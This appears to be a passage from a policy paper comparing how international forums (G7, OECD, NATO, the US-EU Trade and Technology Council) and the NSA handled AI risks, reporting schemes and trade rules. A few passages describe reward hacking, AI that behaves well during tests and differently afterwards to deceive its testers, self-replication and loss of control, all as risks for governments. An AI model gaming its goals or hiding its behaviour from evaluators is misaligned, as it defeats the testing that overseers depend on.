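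Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objected that a company can refuse to join the programme but cannot refuse the NSA's label. But economic aims still limited what the security agencies could get. Trump had rejected an earlier version with a 90-day window because he feared losing the American lead over China.

Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in American policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, a much stronger step than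 anything in the voluntary scheme. DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June told the security agencies to work more closely with AI companies.

The same agencies gained further influence in the autumn. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new federal task force on AI, days after saying that company executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its other members. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force was trying to use existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

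The cryptography dispute of December 2026 shows how this worked in practice. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. These private talks had been under way since the summer. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause it, though VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

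The New York Times had reported something similar on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper said the NSA wanted both companies to stop their cryptography research and confine any later work to a small team that worked closely with the agency. On 8 December the agency disputed such reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to* (Barrett, 2026). The evidence for the request therefore comes from unnamed sources.

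In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had been dealing directly with the government (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had reported these promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

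Three federal bodies, including the NSA, had issued the public warning three days earlier. According to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), they found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA's own notice that day called the discoveries a significant threat. This difference fits Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's finding that security agencies tend to speak of threats where others speak of risks.

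In this case American officials saw a threat in the full sense of the theory, with a likely adversary, secrecy and a request that no ordinary regulator would make. They took it to an intelligence agency, as the fourth explanation predicts, but not to NATO or the Security Council. The explanation therefore seems to account better for which part of a government handles AI than for which international forum does.

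There are practical reasons for this. The leading Western developers are American, so Washington can talk to them without negotiating with other governments. Sharing details of a broken code with thirty allies would also make a leak more likely. VandeHei adds that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills to test the most advanced models and handle a sudden failure of encryption. As in the first explanation, officials turned to the body that already had the expertise. Cryptography is an unusually good fit for the NSA, though, so we can infer less from its role there about risks such as loss of control. The Commerce Department is also still involved. The companies reported to CAISI as well as to the NSA, and the replacement encryption standards they recommend come from CAISI's parent institute.

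Governments have also not developed a shared sense of danger. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts from the United States, the EU and China. The three use similar words, such as safety and risk, but their rules remain very different, which Guo and Zhang attribute partly to the institutions through which each defines AI as a problem. A security forum would need members who agree on what threatens them, and treating AI as a security issue pushes governments apart when they see one another as the threat.

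That could change. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated a treaty. National controls on AI could lead to international ones in the same way, particularly where the danger comes from criminals or terrorists, whom every government fears. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation among economic and security allies. One co-author, Andrew Wyckoff, attended the Takamatsu meeting for the OECD.

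Even among allies, cooperation now depends partly on terms that the public cannot see. American officials finished the testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*, 2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the framework as de facto licensing and asks whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute, which tests American models by agreement with their developers, may need Washington's permission to continue.

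## Did the forum decide which risks were addressed?

Between 2016 and 2022, governments in the economic forums wrote a great deal about privacy, bias and jobs but almost nothing about AI that could help someone build a weapon. One explanation is that the forums pushed catastrophic risk aside, because trade and digital ministers wrote about the problems their own ministries handled and nobody present was responsible for biological weapons. The rival explanation is that the forum made little difference, because the texts contain what governments wanted at the time and would have covered much the same risks wherever officials had met.

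Neither view has a full published defence. The first follows from Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's finding that officials describe AI differently depending on the institution they speak for, but that study covered only American documents. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2024) offers the closest support for the second, observing that the G7's code of conduct aligns closely with policies its members already had.

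The texts allow a partial test. If the forum decided which risks were addressed, the same government should have accepted different lists of risks in different forums, and each forum's list should have changed little over the years. If governments' concerns decided it, their lists should be similar across forums and should change as their concerns changed.

### The risks in the texts

Japan was the first to raise the issue of control. The 2016 handout that its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications brought to Takamatsu had a single line on controllability.

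The version that followed a year later was much more technical. Its drafters, in the Conference toward AI Network Society, listed "loss of control" next to lack of transparency in their opening statement of purpose. They encouraged developers to test systems, before release, in a laboratory or a sandbox, a sealed environment where a system cannot affect anything outside. A footnote gave two examples of what to look for: a system that changes its behaviour as it learns in use, and reward hacking, in which a system formally achieves its goal in a way its developers did not intend. The footnote cites a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues. One example in the paper is a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess and so disables its own vision.

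The drafters also asked developers to consider whether people, or other trustworthy AI systems, could supervise a system effectively and, if necessary, repair it, disconnect it or shut it down. They thought their definition of AI, which mainly fitted the narrow systems then in use, could later cover artificial general intelligence. A telecommunications ministry wrote the document for the G7 and the OECD, yet it covers concerns typical of AI safety researchers.

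But the draft applied only once a system was connected to a network, and it exempted work inside closed laboratories, partly out of respect for academic freedom. Its security principle covered outsiders who might take over an AI system but did not mention people who might use one to make a weapon.

Little of the technical detail reached the OECD's principles of 2019. In August of that year, *Comparison of AI guidelines*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, set eight documents side by side, with a row for human intervention and control. Japan's entry from 2017 includes monitoring and shutdown. The OECD's entry includes safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" but does not mention reward hacking or shutdown. The OECD also put this clause under human-centred values and fairness instead of under safety, so it treated human control mainly as a way of respecting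 people. In its safety principle, the OECD covered misuse only in general terms, asking that systems work properly under normal use and "foreseeable use or misuse".

The ministry's table also includes the Asilomar principles, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute released in 2017. The principles state that advanced AI could bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and that superintelligence should be developed for the benefit of all humanity. So officials in at least one economic ministry had read the argument for taking extreme outcomes seriously, and had put it next to their own guidelines. None of the governments' texts in the table contains anything similar.

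The Trade and Technology Council is a useful case because an early draft of its 2021 statement survives. The draft is *Trade and Technology Council WG1* (2021), a working paper of the Council of the European Union, where EU governments meet. Officials sent it to national delegations on 15 September, two weeks before the Pittsburgh meeting, and marked it for limited circulation, but it is now on the EU Council's website. It is a European proposal, with a blank space for what American agencies were doing.

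The draft committed both sides to common principles, starting with human agency and oversight, and technical robustness and safety. These closely follow the requirements the European Commission's expert group published in 2019. The draft also promised a joint toolkit for evaluating biometric identification, including facial recognition.

The final statement included neither commitment. According to the White House, the two sides would only "seek to develop a mutual understanding" of the principles behind trustworthy AI, and the statement no longer mentioned biometric identification. The negotiators had added a study of AI's effect on employment and wages, and cooperation on technology that protects privacy. They kept the draft's opposition to social scoring and strengthened it with a paragraph accusing authoritarian governments of testing such systems to control their populations. The surviving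 papers do not show who asked for each change. Since the draft was European, the two commitments were most likely dropped because American officials did not want to endorse the EU's list of principles or single out facial recognition.

NATO, a security forum, produced its AI strategy in the same season, in October 2021. Its six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Most would fit easily into an OECD text. Governability comes closest to Japan's earlier concern, because NATO defines it to include the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover only how allies use AI for defence and security, not what a criminal or terrorist could do with a commercial model.

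Little had changed by the end of 2022. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) is dated 1 December, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two sides planned shared definitions of terms such as risk and bias, a common collection of measurement tools, and a tracker of existing and emerging risks. They planned to build the tracker from records of incidents and harms, which would favour risks that had already caused damage. They also planned to forecast future risks in the longer term. They mentioned the "emergent capabilities" of large models, meaning abilities that nobody designed, as a difficulty for testing, and they did not mention weapons.

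The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* came out eleven months later and was very different. In it, governments asked developers to test their models for seven kinds of risk. The first is that a model could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is offensive cyber ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The list also includes control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, a chain reaction that could harm a whole city or community, and bias, privacy and disinformation. Governments also asked companies to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by outsiders or their own staff.

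Much of this list came from outside the G7. On 21 July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the White House to test their models for dangers that included help with weapons, cyberattack and self-replication. Parts of the two documents have almost identical wording. The G7's negotiators added the chain reaction and dangers to democratic values.

The G7 governments asked companies to look for self-replication, which they could do even if they thought it unlikely. The largest harm they described was to a city, an entire field of activity or a community. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* therefore goes too far in interpreting the code as tacit endorsement of the controversial view that AI could threaten humanity as nuclear war does.

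The OECD's May 2024 revision brought back some of what Japan had wanted seven years earlier. According to the OECD, the new text provides that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that cause undue harm or behave in undesired ways. Ministers also added references to disinformation, intentional misuse and environmental sustainability.

The table compares the nine texts.

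| Text | Social and economic harms | Human control | Weapons and cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's proposal, 2016 | Loss of privacy, harm to dignity | Controllability by humans | None |
| Japan's draft, 2017 | Loss of privacy, discrimination from biased data | Reward hacking, supervision, shutdown | Only attacks on AI systems themselves |
| OECD principles, 2019 | Unfairness, inequality, loss of privacy, disruption to work | "Capacity for human determination" | Misuse, in general terms |
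| Trade and Technology Council draft, 15 September 2021 | Social scoring, bias, biometric identification | Human agency and oversight | None |
| Trade and Technology Council statement, 29 September 2021 | Social scoring, bias, effects on jobs | None in the AI annex | Only in the annex on export controls |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Bias | Governability, including deactivation | None involving commercial models |
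| Trade and Technology Council roadmap, 2022 | Bias, environmental effects | None | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Bias, loss of privacy, disinformation | Self-replication, models that train other models | Weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber ability, critical infrastructure |
| OECD revision, 2024 | Adds disinformation and environmental harm | Adds override, repair and decommissioning | Adds intentional misuse, in general terms |

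Neither explanation fits the pattern neatly. The first would not predict that an economic ministry raised loss of control in 2016. But governments in an economic forum took seven years to agree on a text about weapons misuse, which the second can explain only if they had not wanted one earlier.

### What G7 governments were worried about in 2023

Direct evidence of what governments wanted comes from a questionnaire on generative AI that the OECD sent to G7 members to prepare for the Hiroshima talks. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents the answers as a snapshot of the first half of 2023.

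Disinformation came first in the governments' ranking of risks. That autumn, Canada's privacy commissioner told the country's parliament that the order was disinformation, copyright, privacy, then worsening bias and discrimination, according to openparliament.ca. The commissioner had an obvious interest in stressing privacy but put it third and agreed with the overall order. On 7 September, the G7's digital ministers drew a similar list from the report. Their statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists priorities including transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and "security and safety". Catastrophic risk could fall under security and safety, but the ministers did not name it.

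This supports the view that earlier texts contained what governments wanted. If officials still ranked copyright above physical danger in mid-2023, they are unlikely to have insisted on a biological weapons clause in 2019.

However, the survey does not settle the question. The privacy commissioner described it as a survey of the G7's digital and technology ministers, and a defence or health ministry might have ranked the same risks differently.

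The code published on 30 October also does not follow the ranking. Disinformation came first in the survey, but the code lists weapons first and disinformation near the end. Governments may have become more worried in the less than eight weeks between the ministers' statement and the code. More probably, the negotiators focused on the few companies that build the most advanced models, whose dangers differ from those of ordinary chatbots, and used a list that those companies had already accepted in Washington. If so, a government with a prepared text had more influence on the code than the average opinion of all seven governments.

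### A study of 1,041 documents

The nine texts compared may be unusual. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have tried to avoid this problem by studying 1,041 policy documents from a decade of work on AI. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) counts nine international bodies but lists eight: the United Nations, the OECD, the World Trade Organization, NATO, the G20, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific economies.

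The documents come from two studies by Turobov, Coyle and Harding. *Moving beyond competition* analysed 714 documents dating from 2016 to March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the UN. *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025) added 327 from the other four bodies, with the most (99) coming from the African Union.

In both studies the researchers first used a language model to find passages about AI and give each a short label, or code. They had tested this method on the UN documents, as Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2024) describe in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis*. They built a custom version of ChatGPT and gave it handbooks on the subject. They had the model produce codes for each document with a supporting quotation, group them into clusters, and pick out those most relevant to AI. It produced more than 700 codes. The researchers compared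 the results with those of topic modelling, an older statistical method that groups words which tend to appear together. People then reviewed the quotations, combined the codes into themes and drew networks showing which bodies shared which themes.

Turobov found that the bodies' priorities converged, having expected them to split along political lines. Although the bodies differ greatly in members and purpose, their documents share priorities such as accountability for algorithms, help for workers, data protection, security cooperation, and the use of AI in health and climate policy. In the second study, the documents of all four bodies shared ten themes, including the digital economy, gender equality, education and skills, work, and climate.

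This seems to be good evidence against the first explanation, because if the forum decided which risks officials addressed, NATO and the African Union should have had little in common. But the study's account of the early years supports that explanation. The researchers found that from 2016 to 2018, before the organisations converged, each approached AI mainly through its existing mandate: development at the UN, security at NATO, trade at the World Trade Organization and policy coordination at the OECD.

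The themes for each body also remain very different. NATO's include nuclear deterrence, modern warfare and relations with Russia. The World Trade Organization's include biofuels and the removal of protectionist measures, which suggests that the model was often labelling a body's general business instead of its views on AI. The OECD's 17 themes include farming, health care and education, but none covers weapons or loss of control. Its cybersecurity theme does cover AI's effects on national security.

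The shared themes are also very broad. Turobov's leading example is transparency. APEC's documents stress that officials should decide whether to use a system before it goes into service, while ASEAN's stress telling people when AI affects them. The African Union's call for explanations that make sense in local cultures, and the G20's set out common principles that each country applies in its own way. Turobov calls these "functionally equivalent" because they all let people examine and challenge decisions. That may be right, but a similar argument could make almost any two policies look alike. The example also shows how a shared heading can hide disagreement about what to do.

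Turobov argues that the bodies reached similar priorities independently because they faced the same problems, not through coordinated negotiation. This is doubtful for the OECD and the G20. The G20 took its 2019 principles from the OECD's, so their agreement counts as one observation rather than two. Turobov also describes the OECD's principles as a baseline for later work.

Neither study included the G7 or the Trade and Technology Council, the two forums in which governments first negotiated expectations for developers of advanced models. The researchers also chose their subject as part of a project that aims to challenge the idea of an AI arms race.

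Even with those forums included, counting documents could not show which risks governments had considered and rejected. The biometric toolkit is an example. Anyone who coded only the final Pittsburgh statement would conclude that the Trade and Technology Council had no interest in facial recognition, although European officials had proposed a joint project on it two weeks earlier. Themes also do not measure how much a passage mattered, since a sentence in a speech and a clause that governments spent months negotiating can both produce a code. In the pilot study, for example, the model attached a code about regulating autonomous weapons to the UN Secretary-General's call for a ban, in a message to a 2019 AI summit that had no power to negotiate one.

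### One government in several forums

Japan, the United States and the European Commission each worked on AI in more than one forum, so it is possible to see whether the forum changed what they asked for.

Japan's concern with shutdown and reward hacking appears in its own ministry's draft but not in the OECD text it later helped write. The forum seems to have made a difference, but probably not because it was an economic one, since the ministry was economic too. At the OECD, Japan had to persuade dozens of other governments, as well as companies and trade unions in the expert group. The format also mattered, because Japan's draft had several pages of comments and footnotes explaining each principle, while the OECD's members wanted a short text that would not go out of date.

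The Japanese ministry may also have become less interested in the subject itself. The passage on human control in its August 2019 guidelines for AI users suggests that people may be expected to decide, where necessary and possible, whether to rely on an AI system's judgment. That is weaker than a call to check that someone can shut the system down, though users have less power over a system than its developers do.

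The best comparison for the United States is between the texts the Biden administration agreed to at Pittsburgh in September 2021 and at NATO that October. Most EU countries also belonged to NATO, so many of the same governments backed both. Both texts address bias, but only NATO's includes a way to switch systems off. The State and Commerce departments led for the United States at Pittsburgh, and the Pentagon led at NATO. In February 2020, the Pentagon had adopted principles similar to NATO's for its own use of AI, including governability. American officials therefore seem to have brought their own department's list of concerns to each forum.

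This supports the first explanation up to a point. The forum decided which ministry came, and the ministry affected which risks went into the text. But the NATO text does not support the stronger claim that economic forums kept catastrophic risk out. The defence ministers who wrote it in 2021 had good reason to think about weapons, and they also wrote nothing about civilians using a general model to make them. If governments had taken civilian AI to NATO that year, they would probably have written more about reliability and control and less about jobs, and still nothing about biological weapons.

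By October 2023 the United States took much the same position on AI risks in different settings. Biden's executive order and the G7's code both addressed biological weapons and cyberattacks, as had the companies' commitments to the White House in July. The order was a domestic measure that covered the whole government, while digital ministries produced the code. This overlap suggests that once a government had decided which risks to address, working through an economic forum did not prevent it from addressing them.

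The European Commission's experience with biometrics shows how much the result depends on the other party to a negotiation. Its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have restricted the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. Five months later, in Pittsburgh, the Commission could not get even a shared set of measurement tools into a statement with the United States. Subject matter cannot explain the difference, since both the Act and the Trade and Technology Council dealt with markets and technology. The Commission was proposing the Act to its own legislators, but the Pittsburgh statement needed the agreement of a government with different views. Japan's proposals at the OECD were probably limited in the same way.

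### One forum at different dates

The second comparison looks at the same forum at two dates. The OECD had the same basic mandate in 2024 as in 2019, but its members' principles now also covered override, decommissioning and deliberate misuse. In November 2023 the members had also changed the definition of an AI system to recognise that its objectives may be implicit and that some systems continue to evolve after release. These properties make loss of control possible, and Japan's drafters had already pointed to the second in 2017.

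The OECD's staff and experts went further than its members. In November 2024 the organisation published *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives*, which would have been a surprising report from the OECD five years earlier. According to DataGuidance, a service that tracks regulation, the risks in the report include help for malicious cyber activity, harm from AI that is misaligned with people's preferences, and incidents in critical systems.

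The G7's focus changed faster. In May 2023, its leaders suggested topics for the Hiroshima talks, and none of those reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ concerned weapons. Five months later, weapons came first on the list of risks in the G7's code of conduct, although the group's members, the ministries involved and the OECD's supporting role had not changed.

The Trade and Technology Council changed less over its first fifteen months. Its September 2021 text and December 2022 roadmap both concentrate on measurement, bias and trust, as one would expect if mandates had decided the content. Six months after the roadmap, however, its members were drafting a code that fed into the G7's own. Their mandate was the same, but ChatGPT's release had since caused alarm.

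The second explanation therefore holds up better over time. Governments put catastrophic risk into the texts of economic forums soon after they started to worry about it. A supporter of the first explanation can still argue that the forums delayed that worry. Officials who met to discuss growth and trust heard mostly from economists, companies and privacy experts, so they had less chance to learn about other dangers. The best evidence for this argument is Japan's footnote on reward hacking, which reached people preparing work for the G7 and the OECD in 2017 but seems to have had no effect on the agreed texts for years.

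This argument is hard to test, because nobody can observe what governments would have learned in a security forum. The available comparisons give it little support, since the economic forums were slow but no security forum was faster to address the dangers of general models. Diplomats at the weapons talks in Geneva spent the same years on autonomous weapons, and the Security Council did not formally debate AI until July 2023. The G7 published its code two days before Britain and its guests issued the Bletchley declaration, and the code was more specific about what developers should test for.

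### Risks that no forum took up

None of the texts in the table mentions AI that deceives its testers, for example by behaving well during a test and differently afterwards. Japan's drafters came close when they described reward hacking, since a system that satisfies the letter of its instructions can mislead its developers, but they did not describe systems that hide what they are doing. The omission matters because governments relied heavily on testing in the Hiroshima code, and a test reveals little about a system that can recognise it and adjust its behaviour.

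Governments also did not write about a race in which companies or countries skip precautions to get ahead of one another. The Americans and Europeans who met at Pittsburgh promised to avoid a subsidy race over chip factories, but made no similar promise about AI. NATO officials talked about a technological race, as Turobov and colleagues' quotations show, but as one the alliance needed to win. The choice of forum probably does not explain this gap, because the governments concerned were competing in the race, or had companies that were, and so had little reason to describe it as a danger anywhere.

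The forums only partly addressed the concentration of political power. Members of the Trade and Technology Council objected to authoritarian governments that use AI for social control, and G7 members asked companies not to undermine democratic values. Neither group considered that a company, or a faction within a democratic government, might use very capable AI to escape the usual checks on its power. Officials would have found this risk awkward to raise, since it would have meant including their own governments and leading companies among the possible culprits.

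Security forums left the same gaps. NATO's principles cover neither deception nor races, and the weapons convention's mandate did not cover civilian systems that escape their developers' control. An economic body, the OECD, eventually included some of the missing risks in a November 2024 study, which lists misalignment and the risk that developers release AI without enough attention to safety. But the organisation's staff and outside experts wrote the study, and member governments did not have to agree to it line by line.

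## Did the forum limit the tools?

By October 2023 the G7 was asking companies to check whether their models could help someone build a weapon, but it could not force them to. Governments may have ruled out anything firmer by taking AI to trade and communications ministries, which mostly write advice. Or they may have had firmer tools and chosen not to use them on AI.

The closest published argument is in Fahey (2024), *Legal Convergence Through Soft Law?*, which explains that the Trade and Technology Council operated outside Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the article that governs how the EU negotiates and signs binding agreements. The council was a series of meetings between executives, so nothing settled there was a treaty. Yet in March 2023, while the council was still active, the EU and the United States began talks under Article 218 on critical minerals, partly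 so that European minerals could count towards American subsidies for electric cars. Although the talks were unfinished at the council's last meeting, the two sides had started treaty negotiations when they had a reason to.

### Definitions, standards and codes

Shared definitions were the mildest tool these forums had. If American and European officials mean different things by "bias", a company may have to document the same model twice, and test results from one side mean little on the other. Experts from the Trade and Technology Council therefore compiled a glossary and published it in May 2023. It had 65 terms, according to *The Fifth Ministerial of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), from the Washington research institute CSIS. After outside comments, the experts added 13 terms and amended 24 for the April 2024 meeting, according to the council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and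 Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition*.

The OECD's definition of an AI system had more effect. After its members revised it in November 2023, EU legislators put nearly the same wording into Article 3 of the AI Act, and negotiators at the Council of Europe did the same in their treaty. The legislators said in a recital that they wanted to stay close to the work of international organisations, for legal certainty and wide acceptance. Wording that governments agreed in a nonbinding text now helps decide which companies a binding law covers, though not what those companies must do.

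Technical standards are more detailed documents in which experts agree on a way of doing something, such as measuring a model's errors. American and European officials decided early that the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) would not write any. *TTC Working Group 1*, the European Commission's one-page record of an event about the council's AI roadmap, states that the "TTC will not produce standards" and that both sides would keep full autonomy.

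The main international standards come from two private bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, whose members are national standards organisations, including China's. In December 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it follows the standard.

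Economic law can give voluntary standards legal force. Under the AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their product rules on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. This can also limit governments, because one that wants a stricter test than the international standard has to be ready to justify it.

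A code of conduct depends on companies making a public promise and worrying about what customers, staff and regulators will think if they break it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deceptive, so even a voluntary pledge carries some legal risk.

The OECD's traditional tool is peer review, in which officials from some member countries examine another member's policies, question its ministries and publish what they find. For AI, it has a lighter version, an index of how far countries have carried out its 2019 Recommendation.

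Economic forums have created much stronger tools on other subjects. In 1997 OECD members and several other countries signed a binding convention that requires them to make bribing foreign officials a crime, and they review one another's enforcement. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force to combat money laundering. Its recommendations are not binding, but its members evaluate countries against them and publish lists of those with weak controls, which makes banks more wary of dealing with them.

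These cases are strong evidence that an economic forum can produce more than advice. They also suggest why governments issued only advice on AI. The United States had outlawed foreign bribery in 1977 and wanted its competitors' companies to face the same limits. It had no comparable federal law on AI, so a binding agreement would have restricted its own companies first.

### The Hiroshima reporting scheme

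The G7's code of October 2023 included no way to check whether anyone followed it. Digital ministers promised to develop one in a declaration at Trento in March 2024. According to G7 (2024), a summary by the Italian presidency, the members then asked the OECD for ways to monitor how companies applied the code. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer, and the OECD launched the monitoring scheme at the Paris summit in February 2025.

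In the first version, an organisation answered 39 questions, which Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, group under seven headings:

1. how it identifies and evaluates risks
2. how it manages them and protects information
3. what it publishes about its systems
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents
5. how it labels AI-generated content
6. what it spends on safety research
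7. how its work serves wider human interests

The organisation then attested that its answers were accurate, and the OECD published them in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not check whether the answers are true.

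The only penalty is removal from a public list of participants. The OECD may delist an organisation that has not reported for over a year, gave false information, or acted against what it reported. The staff do not verify answers, so someone else would normally have to discover false information or conduct that contradicts a report.

At the end of November 2026, the OECD register held 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both years, as did Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, which suggests that the scheme is broad. More than fifty organisations had pledged to report by the launch of version 2.0 on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026), but only about twenty of them had done so six months later. Amazon and SoftBank had both pledged but had filed nothing since 2025, although the rules call for a report every twelve months. They may be aiming for 15 January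 2027, the cut-off for the OECD's next analysis.

The choice of forum limited who could use this tool. An organisation can take part only if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation. India qualifies through the Global Partnership, so Infosys could file. China meets none of the conditions, so its developers cannot report, although some of them build highly capable models.

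OECD staff who read the first twenty reports found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* also says that companies found the exercise useful internally, because it made their technical, legal and executive teams talk to one another. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of reports, arguing that it would punish honesty and put companies off. That may be true, but a ranking would also let customers and regulators see which companies were doing badly. The OECD calls the scheme a quiet but significant revolution, but it also runs the scheme, so its enthusiasm needs some discounting.

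Bogen and colleagues are more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports were hard to compare because they ran from 9 to 60 pages, and 13 covered the whole company while 10 mixed company policy with details of particular models. Companies described their safety testing but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show whether it worked. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned.

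The questions were partly at fault, because many asked whether an organisation did something but not how. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny also gave short answers and linked to their own documents, which they can change later. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the questionnaire filed a report.

The OECD tried to fix some of this in version 2.0. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and see how they carry it out. The OECD also wanted more small companies to take part and added questions on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. It analysed 31 reports filed between June and September 2026.

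Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, describe the scheme as still voluntary, self-attested and unverified. They recommend asking each company which risks it faces and what it does about each one. In their study of public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, 85% of the developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that people did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were unlisted, so the results may not hold for them.

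Saeri and colleagues think the scheme could develop as climate reporting did. Companies first disclosed their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently. A common framework followed in 2017, and mandatory standards later incorporated parts of it. When Britain required listed companies to include emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. This history supports soft law as a first step, but the cut followed a legal requirement.

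The EU already has such a requirement for the largest models. CeSIA, a French research centre, found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 cover topics that are also in EU rules, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. Of those, 58% (a little under half of all the questions) match the EU rules strongly or partly. A company that complies with the EU rules can therefore reuse much of its evidence in a Hiroshima report. The scheme is still optional for a company with no European business.

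### How trade agreements can narrow a rule

Trade law can also limit what a government does about AI at home. Software companies have long feared that foreign governments would demand their source code and pass it to local competitors. American negotiators responded by adding a clause to several trade agreements. Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since July 2020, bars each government from requiring a company from another member country to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using its software.

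The article makes an exception that lets regulators and courts order a company to make its code available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they protect it from disclosure. Critics of such clauses focus on the word "specific". A law requiring every developer to submit its code before release would not obviously fit the exception, nor would one giving access to independent auditors, who are not regulators. Defenders can answer that "inspection" and "examination" are broad words, and that a regulator who suspects a problem has all the access it needs.

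The clause probably matters less for catastrophic risk than for ordinary harms. Testers usually check whether a model helps with biological weapons by asking it questions and judging the answers, which requires no source code. Deeper tests may require the model's weights, and it is unsettled whether the clause covers them. Article 32.2 also lets a government take any measure it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but the government would have more trouble using that article to defend a routine audit of hiring software for bias. The trade rules therefore limit the tools governments can use against the harms that economic forums discussed most.

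In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for proposals on source code and cross-border data flows in WTO talks on electronic commerce. The Office of the US Trade Representative said it wanted to leave room for domestic debate on regulating technology. Business groups and some senators protested. The text that participants published in July 2024 had no clause on source code, but the United States still did not support it.

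The United States changed its position in the same month as the G7's code and President Biden's executive order, so officials were reconsidering several kinds of technology policy at once. The existing agreements still apply, as do similar clauses in the EU's agreements with Japan and Britain. No government seems to have publicly abandoned an AI rule because of such a clause, but if officials decided against proposing a rule for this reason, there might be no record.

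### Export controls on chips

Security policy offers three stronger tools. Inspectors can visit a site to check that a state is keeping its promises. Sanctions cut a country or company off from trade or finance. Export controls can carry criminal penalties. Of the three, governments have applied only export controls to AI in a sustained way, and the United States has led.

The October 2022 rules covered the chips, the equipment for making them, and help from Americans for advanced Chinese chip factories. They also applied to some chips made outside the United States with American technology. The Commerce Department has changed the controls many times since.

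| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
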